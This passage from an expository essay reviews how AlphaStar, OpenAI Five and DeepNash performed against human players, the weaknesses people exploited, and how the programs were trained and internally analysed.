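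### The matches against TLO and MaNa

An earlier version played two professionals in December 2018. Dario Wünsch (TLO) lost 5–0 playing Protoss, although he specializes in Zerg. A week later Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), one of the strongest Protoss players, also lost 5–0. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (24 January 2019), quotes MaNa as saying he had realized "how much my gameplay relies on forcing mistakes" and on exploiting human reactions.

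DeepMind drew a different agent from the league for each game, so neither man played the same one twice, as Korzekwa (2019) explains in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. If a player spotted a weakness in one game, the next opponent might not have it. This was a fair way to play a mixed strategy, but it made the 10–0 score poor evidence about whether a person could learn to beat any one agent.

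MaNa won the next game, played live on the day of the announcement. His opponent was a new agent that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map, as people do. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), the agent massed Stalkers, a basic ranged unit, and MaNa beat it with careful scouting and a strong force of heavily armoured Immortals. Liu adds that MaNa kept an invisible Observer in AlphaStar's base, watching everything, and AlphaStar did nothing about it.

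MaNa also harassed the agent repeatedly, which means raiding a base or its workers with a small force so that the defender has to react without neglecting the main army. This agent seemed worse than its predecessors at dealing with events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its forces, which made it easy to harass. Korzekwa says MaNa exploited a "blatant failure of the AI to manage its units sensibly".

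Korzekwa suggested three explanations. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have needed more training, or the agents may have had such flaws all along and MaNa only found one in the sixth game. He thought the first two were mainly responsible. Agents with about as much training as this one had lost 94 percent of their league games against those that beat MaNa in December. But he couldn't rule out the third, and noted that people don't win professional tournaments by getting an opponent to repeat the same obvious mistake.

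### Speed, precision and the camera

Irpan (2019) identifies two main complaints about the January results. The agents in the ten wins could see everything within range of their units at once, while a person sees one screenful and a small overview map. The agents could also act very fast at critical moments.

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. Five days later it clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

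Average action rates are misleading because people take many actions that accomplish nothing. Korzekwa found that MaNa's fastest five seconds in the second game came early, when he was switching repeatedly between his workers and his main building without giving orders. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds came in battle, when most of its actions were combat commands that needed precise timing.

Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals. Their peak speeds in combat, measured over five seconds, were usually equivalent to 200 to 350 actions a minute, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar exceeded 500 in combat six times in its five wins against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that speed gave AlphaStar a substantial advantage over MaNa. He is not an expert player and judged by eye which actions belonged to a battle, but the gap is large enough to make his conclusion convincing.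 DeepMind had argued from its internal ratings that the camera agent was almost as strong as the others, but that agent lost its only game against a professional.

For the Battle.net test, DeepMind added a camera view and limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. The game's own counter can count one of these actions as up to three, so short bursts could still register at nearly 800 a minute. On that counter, the final Protoss agent averaged 205 actions a minute and its opponents averaged 234. Its peaks were also much lower than theirs.

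Liu thinks this comparison still understates AlphaStar's advantage. In the published Protoss games, AlphaStar took fewer actions overall than its opponents but more effective actions, about 182 a minute to their 154. People used half of their actions to move the camera, while AlphaStar used about a third. Liu estimates that, excluding camera movements, AlphaStar gave 58 percent more effective commands per minute.

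AlphaStar's camera also differed slightly from a human player's. The program could select its own units anywhere on the map and target places off screen more accurately than a person could. It also received some facts that people have to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy. But its aim on screen was coarser than a professional's. Vinyals put the precision at about half the width of a medium-sized unit. TLO, who worked on the project and is an author of the paper, thought the conditions were very fair and the control was precise but not superhuman.

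In DeepMind's experiments, looser speed limits unexpectedly made AlphaStar weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting battle tactics instead of exploring strategies. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the limits AlphaStar often favoured a single unit and won with one perfectly executed attack, and that he saw more varied play once they were in place.

### The Battle.net test

In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously against European players who had agreed that they might face it. DeepMind tested the imitation policy, a version from 27 days into league training, and the final version. The final version played 30 games with each race, and the matchmaking system chose its opponents.

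| AlphaStar's race | Final rating |
|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 |
| Terran | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 5,835 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, higher than those of 99.8 percent of about 90,000 ranked players. The result was much broader than the December one because it covered all three races, four maps and many opponents.

AlphaStar's rating did not put it above the best humans. When DeepMind checked its rating method, it calculated a rating of 6,334 for TLO, slightly higher than that of AlphaStar's best race. The difference is too small to rank them, because 30 games leave a standard error of at least 130 points under DeepMind's formula. But TLO was not among the very best players, and MaNa was ranked higher than him. Scientific American reported that AlphaStar had beaten "all but the very best humans", which fits the ratings.

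Anonymity also protected AlphaStar, because its opponents usually did not know what they were facing and had little chance of a rematch. DeepMind stopped the test of the middle version early because people had begun to identify it, and used several accounts for the final version partly to avoid this. Vinyals and colleagues write that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". AlphaStar earned its Grandmaster rating against strong players who had not prepared for it, so the rating is weak evidence of how the same players would do after fifty games against it.

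### How people beat it on the ladder

Some players found out afterwards that they had played AlphaStar. Lowko, a Dutch streamer in roughly the top 2 percent, beat an opponent that lifted its buildings into the air after it had clearly lost and dropped workers into his base to fight. In the replay, he saw that it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that every serious player relies on. In other replays that players had shared, Korzekwa saw suspected AlphaStar accounts trap themselves in their own base with buildings, crowd their armies into dangerous bottlenecks and persist with failing tactics.

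Liu studied the 90 replays of the final agents. In one Protoss match, the opponent used a cannon rush. AlphaStar had learned to defend against the ordinary version by sending workers to destroy the turret before it was finished. This opponent changed the plan slightly, placing two other buildings in a narrow space with the turret between them. AlphaStar's workers divided their attacks among the buildings, the opponent completed the turret, and AlphaStar lost.

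In another match, a Zerg player defended with Lurkers, which attack from underground and cannot be targeted unless a detector unit reveals them. AlphaStar had everything it needed to build a detector, but its army kept advancing, taking damage and retreating for several minutes. Other replays show melee units repeatedly trying to attack a target they could not reach. In one, a Dark Templar kept trying to hit a turret surrounded by workers instead of first killing a worker to get through.

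Liu concludes that AlphaStar lacks deduction. A person who knows that Lurkers are invisible and that detectors reveal invisible units can work out that they need detectors without having seen the situation before, but AlphaStar has to learn this from replays or training games. The explanation is plausible, though one replay can't show that AlphaStar never builds detectors against Lurkers. The cannon rush shows the limits of practice more clearly, because AlphaStar had a defence and a small change defeated it.

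Its strategies were also narrow. In 93 percent of the Zerg games Liu studied, AlphaStar built a second base and then attacked with Ravagers, a long-range unit. A StarCraft player who nearly always does the same thing is vulnerable to an opponent who knows what is coming, unless the plan can beat every prepared defence. The balanced poker player could safely announce its strategy because its bluffs and honest bets looked the same. When the final results came out in October 2019, MaNa praised AlphaStar's games but said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

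### Programs that scout and predict

Developers of later StarCraft programs tried to fix some of these problems. *TStarBot-X* (2020) found that a smaller copy of AlphaStar's league kept getting stronger but had little variety in its strategies. The developers added hand-written rules about what to build in response to enemy units. Under one rule, the program makes an Overseer, a detector, after seeing a Lurker. This rule covers the gap in Liu's replay, but a person had to think of it. SCC, another successor, played at about the level of professionals, according to Huang and colleagues, but without AlphaStar's limits on speed.

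Huang and colleagues at Tencent built ROA-Star, which changes both the league and how the program handles opponents. They had noticed that the exploiters in their own copy of AlphaStar gradually stopped finding ways to beat the main agent. DeepMind had also seen its main exploiters decline, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. But the decline could also mean that the exploiters were no longer searching well, and the losses to cannon rushes suggest that weaknesses remained. ROA-Star gives many of its exploiters a fixed human plan to work on. Some refine plans that the main agent already plays well, and others learn unusual plans that it plays poorly.

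ROA-Star also has an explicit prediction network, trained on human games. It uses the enemy units seen so far to estimate how many of each unit and building the opponent has, which technologies the opponent is researching and where the important buildings are. The playing network receives a summary of this prediction as an extra input.

The program also learns to scout using the same predictor. Every 30 seconds in training, it gets a reward if its predictions have become more accurate. For example, if it puts the probability of a hidden building at 25 percent and the building exists, its error on the usual logarithmic scale is 1.39. If scouting raises the probability to 90 percent, the error falls to 0.11 and the reward is the difference. Huang and colleagues say that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively in its published games, which would help explain why cannon rushes caught it unprepared.

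One test left out the new exploiters and compared two versions of AlphaStar trained for five days, one with prediction and scouting and one without.

| Opponent's fixed strategy | Win rate without prediction and scouting | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Void Rays (aircraft) | 54% | 60% |
| Hidden Dark Templars | 50% | 56% |
| Teleporting Stalkers | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptors (explosive artillery) | 48% | 58% |

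The large improvement against teleporting Stalkers is the best evidence here that league practice alone did not make prediction unnecessary. The other gains are small, and both versions had far less training than DeepMind's AlphaStar, so a longer league run might have reduced the difference. The predictor is also a limited opponent model. It estimates what the fog hides but does not represent what an opponent believes or intends, and two opponents who showed it the same units would get the same estimate.

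After ten days of training with all the changes in place, ROA-Star's main agent won an average of 84 percent of its games against the players from both leagues, and 44 percent against its toughest opponent. The copy of AlphaStar averaged 70 percent, but won only 1 percent against its toughest opponent.

Huang and colleagues also ran the kind of test that DeepMind had not. They asked three Chinese professionals to play 20 games each against the same ROA-Star agent on one map, and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. The agent started well, but its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It beat Cyan 12–8 and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. It also won a separate series 3–2 against herO, ranked second among the world's Protoss players.

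Huang and colleagues call the program superhuman, but 32 wins in 60 games against three professionals is not enough to support that claim. They are right that none of the three found a trick that won every time, and this is better evidence of robustness than any available for AlphaStar. But the program's win rate was still falling as the players gained experience, and 20 games gives a professional little time to study an opponent.

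## OpenAI Five: Dota 2

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 almost entirely by playing itself, for the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games over ten months. OpenAI trained it without the two things AlphaStar depended on most, human games to imitate and a league of exploiters. OpenAI (2019) had expected to need new algorithms for such a long and complicated game, but found that it mainly needed more computation.

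### The game and the restrictions

Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, with defensive towers along them. Each side also has a steady stream of weak soldiers, called creeps, that no player controls. They walk down the lanes and attack any enemies they meet. Heroes collect gold and experience, and spend the gold on items that make them stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes. As in StarCraft, fog hides most of the map.

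OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Hand-written rules handled buying items, choosing which abilities to improve, selecting which items a hero kept ready for use, and steering the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes.

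The small pool of heroes is the most important restriction. In an April 2019 Reddit question session hosted by nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, one commenter calculated that 17 heroes make 6,188 possible teams of five and 117 make about 168 million, so the program had mastered about 0.004 percent of the possible teams. Berner and colleagues reply that in a small test, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20 percent slower than with 17. But when OpenAI tried to expand the real program to 25 heroes, its play with the new ones reached roughly the 95th percentile of players, but not professional level, in time for its last big match. That attempt is better evidence than the small test because it involved much higher levels of skill.

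The small pool also made it easy to choose heroes before a game. There are only 4.9 million ways to pick two opposing teams from 17 heroes, so OpenAI could calculate the program's predicted chance of winning for each pairing. The program then picked heroes by minimax, assuming that the humans would always respond with the picks that most reduced its chance of winning. Irpan (2019) points out that this method fails with the full set of heroes, which allows about 2 × 10^16 pairings.

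### One network, five heroes

OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, making about 20,000 decisions per game. For each decision, it receives about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team can see and chooses among thousands of possible actions. It chooses using a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next, so observations from a minute ago can affect its current action. The network has about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

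Five copies of this network play together, one for each hero. They share parameters, but each has its own memory and an extra input that identifies its hero. The copies also receive nearly identical observations, so they almost meet Brown and Sandholm's condition for counting a team as one player. This is why the two-sided theory applies to Dota 2.

People have to click around the map and open menus to find information that OpenAI Five received all at once. It also reacted slightly faster than a person, taking 217 milliseconds on average to respond to an event, compared with about 250 for a person in a simple visual test. An earlier version described by OpenAI (2018) took 80 milliseconds.

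### Rewards that cancel out

It is hard to tell from a win or loss which of 20,000 decisions caused it, so OpenAI also gave the program smaller rewards during the game for things good players try to do. A win was worth 5 points, a hero's death −1, and each unit of gold 0.006.

These rewards could have taught the program a bad strategy in self-play, because two copies might both score well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold. To prevent this, OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. If a hero collects 500 gold, it earns 3 points and each of the five enemies loses 0.6, so the total is zero.

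A setting called team spirit controlled how much the heroes shared. With team spirit τ, a hero that earns ρ on its own receives

(1 − τ) × ρ + τ × (the team's average reward).

At τ = 0.3, the hero that collected the gold gets 2.28 points and each teammate gets 0.18. At τ = 1, all five get 0.6. OpenAI raised τ during training so that heroes first learned to fight individually and later to make sacrifices for the team.

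The program could learn from wins and losses alone, but much more slowly. Berner and colleagues measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80 percent of the time. A small training run that rewarded only wins reached 155, while a hand-written program scored about 100 and the final OpenAI Five scored 254.

Maximizing the detailed rewards also differs slightly from maximizing wins. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55 percent of games against the unaltered version. Training had probably missed this improvement because the change left the detailed rewards about the same.

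### How far ahead training looks

Training also gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives n steps after an action counts for γⁿ of its full value when training judges that action. Berner and colleagues convert this into a time horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. The formula comes from adding up all the weights, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9993 the sum is about 1,429 steps, and 1,429 × 0.133 is 190 seconds. Berner and colleagues call this setting 180 seconds, probably because the exact factor was nearer 0.99926.

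A reward exactly one horizon away counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and rewards beyond the horizon still count, but for less. Over the project, OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds, which gave distant events much more weight.

| Horizon | Discount factor | Weight of a reward 1 minute later | Weight of a reward 10 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 37% | 0.005% |
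| 190 seconds | 0.9993 | 73% | 4% |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 93% | 49% |

Berner and colleagues further trained an already skilled version of OpenAI Five with longer horizons, and it won more often. The gains shrank as the horizons lengthened, but continued up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

Unlike Pluribus, OpenAI Five does not search ahead during a game. The horizon only determines which consequences count when training adjusts the policy. A policy trained this way can give up gold now for control of the map later, but it does so because similar choices led to better results in past games.

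### Self-play and randomization

OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its current self and 20 percent against past versions. OpenAI added the past versions to prevent what it calls strategy collapse, in which a program forgets how to beat old opponents. DeepMind measured the same forgetting under plain self-play.

OpenAI added a new past version every ten training iterations and gave each one a score q. The system chose past version i with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. If the current program beat version i, the score changed by

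qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N × pᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions and η was 0.01. If the current program lost, the score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the fact that some versions play more often than others, so on average each score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current program beats that version. Old versions that always lose gradually drop out of training.

The result is similar to AlphaStar's hardest-first rule, but OpenAI Five had no exploiters. Its past versions all came from the same training run and were trained only to win their own games.

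OpenAI randomized training conditions to give its programs more varied experience. In March 2017 an early program could beat other bots but played poorly against people, and it began winning only after OpenAI varied the heroes' health, speed and starting level in training. Later, a test player kept beating the program until OpenAI added more randomization, after which the program began beating the player. OpenAI Five trained with random teams of heroes and random changes to their items, and sometimes with a penalty for leaving a randomly assigned lane. The item changes were the only part of its training that used data from human games.

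### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI first used self-play for a simpler form of Dota 2, in which one hero fights another and a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. In August 2017 this bot beat several top professionals. It won 10–0 against Arteezy and 6–0 against Sumail, who was considered the best one-on-one player and called the bot unbeatable.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a behaviour that looks a lot like a bluff. A new version of the bot kept losing health at the start of the game. The developers thought something had broken, but the bot was baiting its opponents into attacking too aggressively. It learned to counter the trick through further self-play. As with bluffing in regret minimization, the baiting emerged because it won games.

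A professional player, Pajkatt, had already beaten a version of the bot that week by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. The bot was good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. Pajkatt lured it into fights it predicted it would win, then healed. In training, the bots bought their items from a list of a few dozen combinations. Pajkatt's was not on the list, so OpenAI added it.

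OpenAI then let people at the International, the game's annual world championship, try to beat the bot by any means they liked. Over more than 1,000 games they found three methods that worked:

- In creep pulling, the player repeatedly got the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as they appeared. Eventually dozens were following the player around the map and the bot's tower fell, worn down without its usual support.
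- Other players bought two items, orb of venom and wind lace, that made them much faster than the bot at the start. They used the extra speed to get a quick kill, then needed only one more.
- Several very strong players killed the bot before it could grow stronger by landing three to five "razes", short-range magical attacks, in quick succession.

The last method took great skill, but creep pulling mostly required knowing a trick that the bot had never seen. OpenAI thought it could fix all three by adding them to training, as it had with the wand problem, but it recognized that this would not work in the five-player game, where there are far too many odd situations to list.

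### From two losses to beating the champions

OpenAI Five began beating amateur teams in June 2018. In August it won two games against a team of strong players, most of them commentators and former professionals, and lost the third after the audience chose its heroes. It then lost a private series 2–1 to Team Secret, a professional team.

At the International later that month, the program lost to paiN Gaming, a professional team already knocked out of the tournament, and to a team of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. OpenAI had recently made the rules more realistic by replacing each hero's invulnerable courier with a single courier per team that could die. The program had trained with the new rule for only six days, but OpenAI did not blame the change for the losses.

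OpenAI Five's style of play may have been partly responsible for its losses. Berner and colleagues write that in early training the program tended to choose large group fights over building up resources. It won quickly if the fights went well but had no way to recover if it fell behind. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reports that both teams also took time during the games to trap the program's heroes in places it failed to get them out of.

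OpenAI then trained the program for longer, using eight times as much computation in total. About every two weeks, the developers had to adapt the network to new game rules or new inputs without losing what it had learned, a process they called surgery. From October 2018 to February 2019, OpenAI Five won all ten of its private games against three professional teams.

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a public match, with games of 38 and 21 minutes. OG had won the championship eight months earlier, and Irpan notes that one ranking placed the team only 11th at the time of the match. He did not think this mattered much, because the program had beaten other professional teams and was still improving. Two games alone are weak evidence, but twelve wins in a row against four professional teams make luck an unlikely explanation.

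OG's captain, N0tail, said after the match that OG would win at least one of the next five games, and that over fifty "we'd start winning very very reliably". He believed the program had weaknesses in how it dealt with what each team could see, but OG never played the fifty games that would have tested his prediction.

### The Arena

From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let anyone register for OpenAI Five Arena and play against the program or alongside it. One purpose was to find out whether people could beat it reliably. Irpan predicted that somebody would find a strange strategy the program could not handle.

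OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215, or 99.4 percent. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42. The program's wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, some immediately after choosing heroes, so more than two fifths of its wins tested it only partly or not at all. Without these games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human victory came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports. Even the teams that won at least once lost about three quarters of their games.

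One team, however, won ten games in a row. Its main method was split-pushing, which means attacking in several lanes while avoiding fights with the enemy team. ONE Esports describes how the parts of the plan worked together:

1. The players spread out across the lanes and refused the group fights in which OpenAI Five was strongest.
2. They killed its creeps before the creeps could reach their base. Dota 2 makes buildings much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program's heroes could not simply march in and finish the game.
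3. They used invisibility to attack buildings and escape before the program could catch them.
4. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly, because OpenAI Five was slow to come back and defend it.

This plan made the program's fighting skills less useful without weakening them. An equilibrium player with no starting disadvantage would have at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing ten straight games to the same plan. Because thousands of teams were playing, the streak alone is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, but there is also a clear explanation of why the plan worked.

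### Why self-play had not prepared it

In a self-play game, both teams have the same habits. Berner and colleagues say that at one stage the program's heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whatever came towards them. If both teams play this way, neither gets much practice against a team that avoids fights.

Split-pushing is also hard to discover by trial and error. During training, the program tries small random variations on what it already does. A single hero that wanders off for a few seconds will probably just leave its teammates outnumbered. The plan works only when several heroes stick to it for many minutes and kill the right creeps, and the program is very unlikely to do all of that at once by chance. Playing against past versions of itself does not help much if they never discovered the plan either.

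Randomization exposed the program to many combinations of heroes and items, and to heroes much stronger or weaker than usual, but it was still playing against itself. The random lane assignments came closest to addressing the problem, because OpenAI added them to break up the group of five, but they made little difference in a later small-scale test.

A short horizon is a less likely cause. By the end of training, the horizon was 14 minutes, long enough for the loss of a tower or an undefended base to count heavily against earlier decisions. But even with a long horizon, the program can only learn about situations that occur in its games.

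OpenAI did not publish an experiment that tested this explanation, and it is probably incomplete. The final program did not always move as a group, shifted heroes between parts of the map more often than people do, and avoided fights when it was behind. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, also told players that the hand-written parts of the program were a clear weakness that more training would not remove, whereas the program could still learn about invisibility. The case of Pajkatt's wand is clearer, because OpenAI knew which item combination had been missing.

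In the Reddit session, a spectator complained that the program reacted to what it saw but did not seem to anticipate anything. The spectator wrote that a human team would notice that a certain hero kept attacking the top lane and would set a trap. A developer replied that it was hard to compare the program's play with human reasoning, but that the program had learned to counter the strategies it developed during training. This worked very well against teams that played roughly as it did, but did not help against a team with a different plan, because OpenAI Five, like AlphaStar, kept no model of its opponent from one game to the next.

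### How robust was it?

After the Arena, Brockman said that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". Taken literally, this is fair, since fewer than 1 percent of teams won a game even though players shared the weaknesses they found on Reddit and Discord. According to GamesBeat, the winning players had an average rating of 6,500, far above that of ordinary players. Split-pushing against OpenAI Five evidently took skill and coordination, unlike creep pulling against the 2017 bot.

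The Arena record is much weaker evidence that the program was hard to exploit. The Arena lasted just over three days, and the average team played only two or three games. N0tail thought a world-class team would need many more games to win reliably. The ten-game streak suggests he was right that a team could learn to do so with practice, and nobody knows how many teams would have copied the strategy in another month.

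OpenAI had also switched off learning for the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so every team faced the same version. Teams could therefore more easily repeat whatever worked. A program that kept training might have corrected the weaknesses they found, as Libratus tried to do overnight. But a fixed policy is a fair test of what the program had already learned.

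The strongest evidence against OpenAI Five's robustness came from Rerun, a new copy that OpenAI trained from scratch between May and the summer of 2019, using the final version of the code and the game rules. Training Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, because it didn't have to adapt to changes. Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and Berner and colleagues stopped training it while it was still improving.

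That put OpenAI Five at least 48 percentage points below an equilibrium player against Rerun, which OpenAI had not trained specifically to beat OpenAI Five. So although OpenAI Five had just won 99.4 percent of its games against the public, it was still far from the best possible play, even in the reduced game.

However, Rerun was not necessarily harder for people to exploit. It learned through the same kind of self-play and could easily have had the same trouble with split-pushing. OpenAI had ended the competitive part of the project by then, and it never held an event like Arena for Rerun.

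## What the programs represent about their opponents

In describing the challenges of Dota 2, Berner and colleagues write that strong play requires "modeling the opponent's behavior". OpenAI Five played very strongly without any component designed for this. Either strong play doesn't require such modeling, or the network learned something like an opponent model during training without anyone planning it. The minimax theorem is compatible with both explanations.

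It is easy to tell what Libratus and Pluribus represent about their opponents, because their strategies are tables and their calculations follow written procedures. Researchers have to examine the internal workings of the programs that run on neural networks to find this out.

### Reading OpenAI Five's memory

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small neural networks, called decoders, to predict future events using only the memory that OpenAI Five's network carries from step to step. One decoder predicted whether a hero would soon destroy an enemy building, and another whether the enemy would destroy one of the program's buildings. Others predicted where a hero would go and whether it was about to kill or be killed.

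For events such as the destruction of a building or a hero's arrival somewhere, the correct answer is 1 just before the event and shrinks with every step further back in time:

yₜ = max(γ × yₜ₊₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens in the next step and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1 − 1/900 and 7.5 steps a second, the answer is 0.78 half a minute before a tower falls and 0.47 a minute and a half before. If the tower never falls, the answer is 0. For kills and deaths, the decoders instead predicted a sum of the coming rewards or penalties, with later ones counting for less.

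Training data came in 34-second slices, so most slices ended before the event the decoder was supposed to predict. In those cases, the formula used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice, in place of the unknown outcome, as the basis for the training targets at earlier moments. Value functions are trained in much the same way.

Training the decoders barely changed the program itself. According to Berner and colleagues, only the predicted chance of winning could influence the main network, and its weight was very small. Any information in the memory about coming enemy attacks therefore came from ordinary training.

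Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They measured recall, the share of events that a decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, but they show the results only in graphs, without stating the values. Predictions about the program's own team were best with version 10,000 of the network, while predictions about the enemy kept improving until the last version, 56,000. Correct predictions also came earlier as training went on, and they conclude that the program planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. This lead time is generous because they counted from the earliest moment at which a decoder was right.

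The paper does not explain why the enemy predictions took longer. One plausible reason is that all five heroes on a team share the same network and see nearly the same things, so their next objective is largely the network's own decision, while it has to infer the enemy's next objective from a partial view of the map. Better-trained enemies may also have been more consistent, and so easier to predict.

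The enemy in these games was also OpenAI Five, so a decoder could do well even if the memory held only what OpenAI Five would do in the enemy's position. The test could not show any sensitivity to a particular opponent's habits. For play against people, Raiman and colleagues examined the two games against OG by eye. In the first, the decoders predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was in position to make it. In the second, they stopped predicting an attack on a tower when a human player's hero came to defend it. These examples mostly concern the program's own plans.

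The program also gets some information about enemies without having to infer it. When an enemy hero disappears into the fog, the program still receives the hero's last visible position and the time since it was last seen.

### Information a network holds and information it uses

A decoder can find information that the network never uses. Suppose a network plays B in the bluffing game, and its memory records only whether A has bet. If A plays the balanced strategy, a decoder can extract from that memory the probability that A has the worst hand, which is 1/3 after a bet and 1 after a check. This wouldn't show that the network has a range for A, because the network might just call half of all bets at random, which is the equilibrium strategy, and never calculate a probability for A's hand.

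OpenAI Five's memory could hold a lot of information about its opponents that the policy hardly uses. The memory feeds both the policy and the value function, which is used only during training. The value function predicts future reward, and enemy successes reduce that reward, so its predictions are more accurate if the memory encodes that a tower is about to fall.

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information inside it by changing that information and seeing whether the play changes too. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Othello, a board game with no hidden information. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves, found that they could decode the whole board from its internal state, and then altered that state to show a different piece on one square. The network's later moves changed accordingly,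 which is much stronger evidence that it uses the board information than decoding alone.

To run the same experiment on OpenAI Five, researchers would edit its memory until a decoder predicted an enemy attack on the top tower, change nothing else, and see whether the heroes went to defend the tower. Raiman and colleagues do not report doing this.

Even a positive result would not show that the program represents what the enemy is thinking. Four enemy heroes walking towards a weak tower will probably attack it, and a network can learn this from thousands of similar scenes. Attributing a belief or a goal changes the prediction mainly when the opponent is wrong about something. For example, the enemies should attack if they have not seen a hero hiding beside the tower, but may turn back if they have. A test would compare the program's predictions in positions that look alike to it except for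 evidence about what the enemies have seen. It would also have to rule out that the network had merely memorized which sightings usually come before a retreat.

### DeepNash: Stratego without a belief model

Stratego seems the most likely board game to force a program to keep track of hidden facts. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two are, and the weaker one usually comes off the board. An opponent's pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. DeepStack and Pluribus keep a number for every possible hand, and Stratego has far too many arrangements for their methods.

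DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, does not use a range. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain that they built no explicit model of the opponent's hidden state and used no search. A single network takes in DeepNash's own pieces, the last 40 moves and the types each piece could still be, given what both players have seen. The network learned entirely through self-play.

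Its training method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, deals with the cycling that spoils naive self-play. Each player has a reference policy, and the method changes the reward to

reward − η × ln(own probability / own reference probability) + η × ln(opponent's probability / opponent's reference probability),

where the probabilities are those of the actions the two players took. A player pays for choosing an action more often than the reference does, and gains when the opponent does so. This damps the swings enough for both policies to settle. They then become the new references, and the process starts again.

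Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Two players secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose at random. If the reference strategies choose heads 99.9 percent of the time and η = 0.2, the first round settles with one player choosing heads 89.6 percent of the time and the other 26.3 percent. In such simple games, repeated rounds provably converge to the equilibrium. DeepNash approximates the same procedure with a neural network, but nobody can calculate how exploitable the result is, because finding the best reply to a Stratego strategy is too hard.

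DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website in April 2022, which put it third in the site's rankings. Some of its moves looked like mind games. In one match it chased an 8 with a Scout, a very weak piece, as a player might with a 10, the strongest piece. The opponent brought up the Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way.

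In another match, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 but had revealed none of its remaining pieces, and it estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent. The estimate evidently gives a lot of weight to keeping pieces hidden from the opponent. DeepNash could have learned this from self-play alone, because the network's input shows which of its pieces the opponent has seen, and the side with more hidden pieces presumably won more often.

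The Gravon result probably overstates DeepNash's strength. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and that its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues built a competing program, but these are facts about the event, and they are consistent with DeepNash playing at expert level without surpassing the best humans.

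### Ataraxos: adding a learned belief

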